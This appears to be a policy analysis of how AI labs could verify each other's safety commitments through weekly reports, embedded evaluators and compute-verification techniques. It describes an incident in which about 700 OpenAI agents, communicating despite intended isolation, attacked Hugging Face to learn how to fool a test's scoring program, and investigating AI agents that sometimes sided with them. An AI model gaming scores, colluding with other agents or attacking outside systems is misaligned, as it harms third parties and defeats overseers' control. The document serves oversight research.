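Labs could also report whether they had completed an agreed set of tests before staff began using a new model. A list of named tests with a yes or no beside each would be easier to compare than a count such as "nine out of ten tests completed", since each lab might choose its own ten and the missing test may be the most important. The answers would change only when a lab had a new model ready. A lab could avoid the commitment by calling a model an experiment, so the commitment would have to define internal use,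 for instance as the first time an agent based on the model can change the company's code.

Spending and compute are weaker evidence of care. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, as did about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much compute, as Raj notes. Its calculation shows that a lab can measure such a share for a single week. But Anthropic published the result about two months later, so it has not shown that it can produce the figure quickly.

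### Does a higher incident count mean a lab is less safe?

A lab that looks harder for incidents will usually report more of them. Suppose Lab A has 40 incidents in a week and detects 80% of them, while Lab B has 100 and detects 10%. Lab A reports 32 and Lab B reports 10, so Lab A appears about three times as dangerous, although Lab B had two and a half times as many incidents. If Lab B has another 100 incidents the next week but doubles its detection rate, it will report 20 and seem to have become less safe.

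Similarly, if Anthropic had been reporting how many real systems its models had broken into during tests, the count would have stood at zero for months, then risen to three in July after the company reviewed its old transcripts. A rival that treated the increase as a sign of falling standards would have been penalizing Anthropic for doing that review.

An evaluator could correct for this by planting harmless fake incidents. If she planted 50 at each lab and the monitors caught 40 at Lab A and 5 at Lab B, she would estimate detection rates of 80% and 10%. Dividing the reported counts by these rates gives the true totals of 40 and 100. But 5 catches out of 50 are consistent with a rate of about 5% or 20%, so Lab B's real total could plausibly be from 50 to 200. The estimated totals would also be too low if the monitors caught fake incidents more easily than real ones.

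Labs would also have to agree on what to count, because Anthropic could honestly give any of three figures as its number of near misses. Its first monitoring system blocks almost 5,000 decisions a week. Its second, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes around 50 of the most urgent cases to people, according to Mint.

New laws could provide common definitions. IFP concludes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require labs to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use of a model was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover cases where an internal model shows, without prompting, that it could substantially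 speed up or automate AI research. Labs would then have a specific event to report instead of a vague warning about self-improvement.

Serious incidents are too rare for a weekly count to be very informative. If a lab has four a year at random times, it will report none in about 93% of weeks, and if it has eight, in about 86%. Near misses happen more often, so they can show a change sooner, but they are also easier to leave out of a report. If rivals responded to a high count by abandoning their own promises, a lab could protect itself by watching its agents less closely, which would lower its count.

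### Which figures suit which promises?

A rival could use some of these figures to check others. If a lab reported little capabilities research and no change in perplexity, but its released models kept improving quickly, the rival would have reason to ask about post-training or undeclared chips. To mislead the rival, the lab would have to distort several reports and keep them consistent with one another. The table compares the main measures, including the compute share reported under VCAD.

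| Measure | Does it track the promise? | Can it change within a week? | Can labs compare it? | How could a lab distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share for capabilities research | Well for a cap on research effort; poorly for a cap on capability | Yes | With agreed categories and conversion rates | Mislabel research or use undeclared chips |
| Log-perplexity | Partly; it misses post-training | Only during pretraining | With shared test data and scores per byte | Make the model predict certain tokens badly |
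| Share of research led by AI | Partly; it shows automation but not speed | Yes, but a small change may be an error | Not yet | Break general instructions into narrower ones |
| Share of AI-designed experiments that people review | Well for a promise of human oversight | Yes | With an agreed definition of a review | Approve work without reading it |
| Share of agents' work under monitoring | Well for a promise to monitor | Yes | If the total covers every system | Leave some systems out of the total |
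| Tests completed before internal use | Well for a promise to test | Only when a new model is ready | With an agreed list of tests | Run weak tests or call the model an experiment |
| Safeguards switched off | Well for a promise to keep them on | Yes, within hours | With an agreed list of safeguards | Leave out a failure, or never look for one |
| Incidents and near misses | Indirectly | Near misses can; serious incidents rarely do | Only with common definitions and known detection rates | Look less hard or define incidents narrowly |

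## Who would check the reports from inside a lab?

When a lab reports its own figures, it can leave a system out of a total or call a new model an experiment, and a rival that sees only the figures would probably never notice. Someone has to check the figures against the lab's internal records, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do it. In his September essay, he says they should verify that a lab follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could raise concerns about a model long before its release.

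Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners have to be inside to spot dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove her, whereas a lab invites its evaluators. The examiner also reports to her agency, which generally keeps her findings confidential, so banking offers a precedent for inspecting a company from inside but hardly for sharing the findings with its competitors.

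### Who is inside the labs now?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the question is important enough.

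METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

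These are generous terms, but they may not cover a compute report. According to Clubic, Anthropic counts details of its training and its computing power among its commercial secrets. METR might therefore be able to confirm how much compute goes to capabilities research but not publish the figure.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI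 has approved beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests largely on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a later White House agreement and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

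Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter a great deal for promises not to do something. If an engineer mentioned a training run that appears in no log, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm the run. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. Rivals would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not that it concerned a hidden run.

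OpenAI had tried stricter conditions in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from the summary, but said they expected more openness in future.

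### What did six days at OpenAI reveal?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives the fullest picture of what outsiders can learn inside a lab. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe the six days they worked on OpenAI's premises. They agreed the terms on 29 July, stayed for two days, and returned twice in August at OpenAI's invitation. They published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after they started and more than six weeks after the attack began.

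About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own servers, but the agents' written reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

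The return visits gave the investigators a much fuller set of transcripts. At first, they worked with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

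An evaluator could test the completeness of a compute log in much the same way, by picking hours of electricity use at random and looking in the log for the jobs that account for it. But she would miss any activity absent from both records. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, had also passed files to one another through outside services, which the message board data did not cover.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some quantities and some context on how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that they couldn't mention, and they stated that it had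 not.

The agreement's scope left larger gaps. It covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The day before the agreement, METR had set out what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators could do neither with the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. Rivals therefore learned very little about whether OpenAI had made another attack less likely, though they learned a good deal about why the agents attacked.

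Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and sometimes took the side of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work, and by the third visit it had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

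### Can anyone verify that a model is safe?

A month after the investigation, Cotra objected in her own name that companies' claims about risk are still too vague to verify. She added that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks the field's greatest need is far more concrete evidence. She wants companies to publish much more of it, and outside investigators to produce more by testing their own hypotheses, as scientists do, instead of judging a company's safety case right or wrong.

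Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views. One reason is that sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they turn to other labs' public reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Published evidence would also help outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a lab to get away with choosing friendly ones.

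The strength of her objection depends on the claim. Suppose a lab claims to have used no more than 15% of its declared compute for capabilities research. If the labs had agreed on categories, an evaluator could probably check this claim now, within a margin of error, by sampling the log. The same is true of a claim that a monitor covered all of a lab's agents, or that no training run above a certain size began last week.

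Apollo's assessment of OpenAI includes a claim that is harder to check, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would disprove it, but finding none supports it only if Apollo would probably have detected an attempt. If OpenAI's monitors caught half of the attempts that Apollo staged, a real attempt would have about an even chance of going unnoticed. Apollo therefore also plans to assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

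Nobody can yet verify a claim that a model is safe. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator inside the lab has the same difficulty, because none of the lab's records show whether that happened. She could still confirm that the lab ran the tests it had promised and publish the evidence for others to judge.

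If weekly reports covered only the commitments an evaluator can check, labs might focus on those and neglect the rest. For example, a lab could stay under its compute cap every week while its models became harder to control.

### Who pays the checker, and who can dismiss it?

Evaluators who depend on a lab for money have a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR relies on donations, and it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the labs. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth in six days. If the labs stopped providing free computing, METR would need to raise a lot of money for such work.

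AVERI, which also audits AI companies, has a similar policy. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six of the companies. AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. When asked how audits could be funded on a larger scale, AVERI's Miles Brundage, who also worked on the 2019 paper about cooperation between AI companies, raised the possibility of pooled industry funding.

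A lab can also get rid of an evaluator without cutting off any money. METR carried out a risk assessment with several companies early in 2026, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic made its present commitment voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement too, with some damage to its reputation. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would make it much harder for a lab to remove them.

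Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). Amodei describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the Accord. But an auditor who visits periodically would see much less than an evaluator who works in the building. If the companies treat the role like financial auditing, each will choose and pay its own auditor and can replace it with a more agreeable one.

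A standards body, which Hassabis has proposed, could collect a levy from every lab and assign the evaluators itself, so that no single lab could dismiss an evaluator who had embarrassed it. The body could also require every evaluator to ask the same questions, which would let labs compare the answers. But the labs would probably have a say in running it, and they might agree on standards that all of them could easily meet.

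A government office would have the strongest position, because taxpayers would fund it, labs could not fire it, and the law could let it demand records. But a new government could cut its budget or tell it to go easy on the industry. It might also be unable to share its findings with rival labs, since the confidential incident reports that California and New York will collect do not go to rivals. A law would have to provide for that sharing explicitly.

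The entries for the auditor, the standards body and the government office assume that they work in the ways just described.

| Checker | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | What could it tell rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Donors; the labs provide free computing | Presumably Anthropic | Whatever it publishes, after limited cuts |
| **Auditor under the Accord** | The lab | The lab's board | Only what the lab agrees to release |
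| **Standards body** | All labs, through a levy | The body's board | Whatever the labs agree to when they join |
| **Government office** | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever the law allows |

A combination may work better than any of these alone. For example, a standards body could pay METR's staff and decide where they work, while a government office could step in when a lab refused to hand over its records. METR already has some public funding. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

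### Are six people enough, and would they stay independent?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that reading the documents an employee receives would take up most of the team's time, and that something would always go unreviewed. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would treat Anthropic's arrangement as a pilot and judge the company by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

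Small teams have found serious flaws, as two researchers did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. But finding one flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain, and checking a statement of compliance is closer to confirming that none remain. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of the decisions that Anthropic's monitor makes in a month. They could read a sample, or have AI read the decisions and accept the kinds of errors that Wijk and colleagues describe.

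More staff would not solve everything, because an examiner can see a problem and still not press hard enough. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had already identified weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. This is a single case, and banks that supervisors kept out of trouble attract far less attention.

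Embedded evaluators may be more vulnerable to this kind of capture, in which a checker comes to favour the company it checks, because they need the lab's goodwill to get in and work beside its employees every day. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. If evaluators feel this pressure after six days, those who stay for a year will probably feel it more.

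Rotating evaluators between labs would weaken such ties, but labs would worry more that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality meant to limit that risk, from public information to material that only a small internal group can see. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. A simpler safeguard against capture would be to have two evaluators from different organisations sign each statement, with either able to record a disagreement.

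### Could an evaluator sign a weekly statement?

METR's published assessments take much longer than a week. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. The reviewers had to judge complicated arguments. A weekly statement could cover only questions that evaluators could answer from records they already knew how to read.

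In the invented example below, Lab A has promised not to start a large training run, to keep capabilities research to 15% of its compute, and to monitor all its AI agents.

> **Lab A: statement for 4 to 10 January 2027**
>
> **Training jobs on more than 5,000 chips for more than 48 hours:** none found.
>
> **Capabilities research at or below 15% of declared compute:** yes, allowing for the agreed margin of error.
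>
> **All agents' work under monitoring:** could not tell. Records for one internal platform arrived too late.
>
> **Evidence:** the full job log, electricity records for every declared data centre, bills for rented chips, and 100 randomly chosen hours of chip time.
>
> **Not covered:** chips that appear in none of these records, and whether any model is safe.
>
> **Cuts requested by Lab A:** none.
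>
> *Signed on 13 January by two evaluators from different organisations.*

The first answer is "none found" because the evaluators cannot rule out a run on hidden chips. How reliable the answers are depends on the checks behind them. If the evaluators traced 100 randomly chosen hours of chip time and found every one correctly categorized, they could be about 95% confident that less than 3% of the lab's declared compute was miscategorized. If each hour of chip time took 15 minutes to trace, the sample would take 25 hours, or about a tenth of a six-person team's working week. Checking electricity records and bills would take longer at first, but much of that work could become routine. Technical tools might eventually do some of the checking while showing the evaluators less of the lab's work.

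Evaluators need the right to write "could not tell." If Lab A could delete that answer without anyone saying so, rivals might assume that the evaluators had found nothing wrong. The terms of OpenAI's summer pilot would have allowed an undisclosed deletion. Under Anthropic's current terms, METR could at least say publicly that it objected.

A weekly statement gives readers almost none of the evidence that Cotra wants to see. The evaluators could also publish a review of their methods, error rates and mistakes every few months, so that outsiders could judge whether to believe the weekly statements. If the first review showed that a sample had missed something important, rivals would know to give the statements less weight.

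METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its team at Anthropic cannot share what it knows even with METR colleagues who work on other projects at Anthropic. Each lab would have to authorise its evaluators to release the statement, within the limits that competition law sets on what rivals may learn about each other.

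## Can a report be checked without exposing a lab's secrets?

An evaluator inside a lab can check its job log by reading the code, data and results behind the entries. Labs limit evaluators' access to this material because competitors would want it too. Several techniques would let an evaluator, or an auditor outside the lab, check the entries while learning much less.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an auditor's task into confirming that a lab did the work it declared and confirming that it did no other large-scale work. For the second part, the auditor has to check that the lab's log is complete. She can test a false entry against the lab's files, but to find a missing entry she has to start from evidence outside the log, such as the number of chips the lab owns or the electricity they use.

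A lab that wanted to cheat would try to get past the weaker check. If an auditor has a 95% chance of spotting a false entry but only a 20% chance of noticing a secret cluster of chips, her chance of catching such a lab is about 20%.

### How can a lab commit to a log without showing it?

In a cryptographic commitment, a lab shares a hash of its log, which is a short string of characters that a formula calculates from the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file's contents from the string. Anyone who later sees the file can use the hash to confirm that the lab has not changed it since sharing the hash.

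Suppose Lab A closes its weekly log on Sunday night. It hashes each entry together with a secret random number, so that no one can guess an entry and check the guess against the hash. It then hashes the whole list of hashes and sends the final string to the auditor. On Monday the auditor chooses which entries to inspect. Lab A shows her those entries, their random numbers and the hashes of all the others, and she recalculates the final string. If Lab A had rewritten an entry after learning her choice, the result would not match the string it sent. She learns nothing about the other entries except how many there are.

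A lab can still commit to a false log, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines two checks. Comparing hashes shows whether anyone has altered a record, and repeating the calculation shows whether the recorded result is right. Frequent commitments also make lying harder, because a lab that sends a hash every night has to invent each false entry before it knows how the project will turn out.

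Labs could start making commitments almost at once, since hashing a log takes only ordinary software. Tools that record training automatically are less advanced. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces signed and hashed training records, but only for simple models that work with tables and images.

### Can the auditor repeat the work?

The auditor can check whether a training run happened as declared by repeating parts of it. A lab saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one.

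She cannot simply train the model again from scratch, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different, equally valid models (*SciCheck*, 2026). The method in *OVIG* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the order of the data, the randomness and the update rule before training starts, then rerunning selected intervals of the training.

Even then, the results may differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. If a chip keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The auditor therefore has to allow a margin of error, and a lab could try to hide small changes inside it.

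Reproducing a model's answers to customers is easier. Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation and a fairly simple remedy for each. For example, the lab can record the random numbers the model used, or do the arithmetic in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

Records of training that the lab never did, but that still pass a re-run, are harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues suggest extra tests, such as requiring a random order of training data and checking that each checkpoint has memorized the data just used to train it. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it goes, which is common in reinforcement learning.

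Re-running requires the model, which is one of a lab's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a "trusted cluster", where the auditor supplies and guards the machines and the lab controls everything that leaves the room. The model and code go in, and only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail, comes out.

Attestation could avoid some of this re-running. A chip uses a secret key to sign a certificate that identifies the code and data behind a result. The certificate can contain hashes of both, so the auditor need not see either. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, by the maker of one such tool, describes verifying a medical imaging model's results without repeating the work. A related chip feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program they have all approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used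 it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

A certificate is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

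### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a lab misreports 2% of its chip time. If the auditor checks 150 randomly chosen hours, the chance that all of them were reported correctly is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of picking at least one misreported hour. For the same confidence, she needs about 300 checks if the lab misreports 1% and about 600 if it misreports 0.5%. The number of checks she needs is almost the same whatever the lab's size.

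The auditor should sample hours of chip time rather than entries in the log. Suppose Lab A logs 10,000 jobs in a week, and one that it describes as customer service is really a week-long training run on 1,000 H100s. The run uses 168,000 of the lab's 8.4 million H100-hours, or 2%. If the auditor picks 150 jobs at random, she has a 1.5% chance of picking the run. If she picks 150 H100-hours at random and looks up the job behind each, she has a 95% chance of finding it.

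Checking this many hours need not take much compute. If each check repeated one minute of work on 1,000 H100s, 150 checks would use 2,500 H100-hours, or 0.03% of Lab A's compute for the week.

The 95% figure assumes that every check of a misreported hour exposes the lie. If only half of those checks do, the chance of catching the lab falls to 78%. Honest work can also fail a check by accident. If this happens once in 1,000 checks, an auditor who makes 150 checks a week will have at least one false alarm in about seven of the year's 52 weeks.

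An auditor limited to 30 checks a week would have a 45% chance of finding 2% misreporting in the first week, and a 95% chance within five weeks if it continued. Even 45% might be enough to deter a lab. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the rule that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 45%, the loss would have to be a little over twice the expected gain.

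### How could anyone find work that the lab left out?

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on what a lab could have done with its own hardware. The auditor can compare the serial numbers in the lab's data centres with the chip maker's sales records to look for chips the lab bought but cannot show her. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. AI data centres look much like other data centres from outside, and several small ones could train a model together.

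The auditor then has to account for the chips' time. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and well-run training achieves half of that. A declared run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations should then take a million chip-hours. If the electricity meters show that the chips were active for 1.25 million hours, the lab may have used 250,000 of them for something else, or its training may have run at 40% efficiency instead of 50%. Baker and colleagues therefore think such measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work.

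The pattern of electricity use may reveal more. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted activity, with the chip either answering prompts or idle. The detector then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training, even when he disguised the training in any of five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

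At that rate, Lab A's 32,000 chips would set off about 600,000 false alarms a week, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. An auditor might cope by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands. But Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. The detector can also miss training if the recordings of permitted work are faulty.

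His detector treats all training as forbidden, but a lab with a 15% cap on capabilities research would still do some legitimate training. The method would work best on chips that a lab has set aside for customers.

A lab could also wire those chips to make them unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Slow connections can carry text answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that large training runs usually need. An auditor could check the cabling with inspections and cameras, without seeing any code. Better methods of training over slow connections could eventually make this limit ineffective.

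Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could also reveal missing log entries. In Cankaya's design, taps inside the data centre would hash the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes, while the lab kept the data for later random checks. If the lab ran a job without logging it, the auditor would have hashes that corresponded to no entry in the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a similar device for the link between a data centre and the outside world.

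Taps and meters do not help with chips the auditor does not know about. To find rented ones, she could ask cloud providers, which usually bill by the chip-hour. If Lab A secretly rented 5,000 H100s at $2 an hour, it would owe about $1.7 million a week. An accountant might find the payments in the lab's books even if the provider refused to answer, but payments through a partner company would be harder to trace.

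Hidden projects also need people. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose everyone who knows about a hidden project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if 20 do. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could make staff reports less effective by reducing the number of people a project needs.

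They suggest that all relevant staff visit the auditor regularly, so that nobody can tell who has raised a concern. The auditor could show employees what the lab has declared about their own work. An engineer who had never suspected the lab of cheating might then notice that a project is missing.

### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect both false and missing declarations, so if one failed, the others might still work. They concluded in 2025 that methods based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Without substantial progress in research, cheats could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors.

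Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, give a similar picture:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed records of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1 to 2 years |
| Sensors for power or network traffic | High | 1 to 3 years |
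| Secure areas on chips for approved programs | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Re-running samples of work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1 to 6 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates, which assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Political will on that scale has not followed, so the remaining times have probably not shrunk by two years.

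Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that were under way in 2026. Amodo, an engineering company that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's test, is building a system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat verification methods and publish the results, including failures. These are the builders' own descriptions, and a few racks are a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab runs.

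One commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, recommends starting with checks on how models are used. Until checks on training are ready, auditors would examine the finished models.

### What is easier between companies?

Both reports deal with agreements between states. Baker and colleagues assume that a government might help its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI companies cheat together. Some of the hardest problems disappear if an auditor can trust one of these parties. If she trusts a chip's built-in performance counters, for example, she does not need outside sensors to estimate how much the chip computed.

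Two American labs that buy their chips from Nvidia are easier to check, because Nvidia has little reason to falsify the counters for either of them. Google is harder to check because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so an auditor who relied on the supplier's records would be relying on Google's own.

A shared legal system helps too, because labs could sign a contract that gives the auditor access to records, and a court could enforce it. Baker and colleagues consider asylum as an incentive for whistleblowers, but an employee of an American lab would have little need for it. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, and labs have already begun to admit evaluators.

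Rounding errors, convincing fake records and honest inefficiency complicate checks between companies just as they do between states. Companies also have no intelligence agencies, and an American court may be unable to force a foreign data centre's operator to hand over its records.

### Which checks could run every week now?

These judgements assume that the labs cooperate:

| Check | Could it run weekly now? | What the checker learns |
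|---|---|---|
| Hash of the job log | Yes | The number of entries, until she opens some |
| Tracing random hours of chip time | Yes, from inside the lab | The code, data and purpose of the sampled jobs |
| Chip inventory | Yes for changes; a full count takes longer | The number, type and location of chips |
| Electricity records for each data centre | Yes | How busy the chips are |
| Records of cloud providers and chip sellers | Yes, with the lab's permission | Spending and total capacity |
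| Confidential talks with staff | Yes, with some of the staff each week | Answers to an agreed set of questions |
| Re-running samples of work | Only in small trials; needs a trusted cluster | Pass or fail |
| Certificates from chips | Only on chips with the right features, and with limited security | Which code and data the chip used |
| Sensors on each chip | No; needs thousands of new devices | Patterns of activity |
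| Network taps | No; needs new devices and software | Hashes of the traffic |

The checks that are ready to use generally reveal more to the checker than those that need new hardware. Even a data centre's electricity use can be sensitive. Scher and Thiergart note that Meta saw sudden power swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1, so a meter might show when a lab has begun a large training run.

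Weekly checks could shorten the time labs have to keep sensitive data. A lab has to store customers' requests until the auditor has chosen a sample to re-run. With quarterly checks, it would have to keep some conversations for three months. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to costs, so the main concern is confidentiality. They suggest keeping the data for perhaps a few days if the auditor finds nothing wrong.

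## How often should labs report, and what should follow a bad report?

An evaluator who checks a lab every week will usually discover a broken promise sooner than one who checks every quarter, but she will also accuse honest labs more often. Suppose five honest labs report weekly, and each report has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The labs make 260 reports a year, so they can expect 2.6 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 93%.

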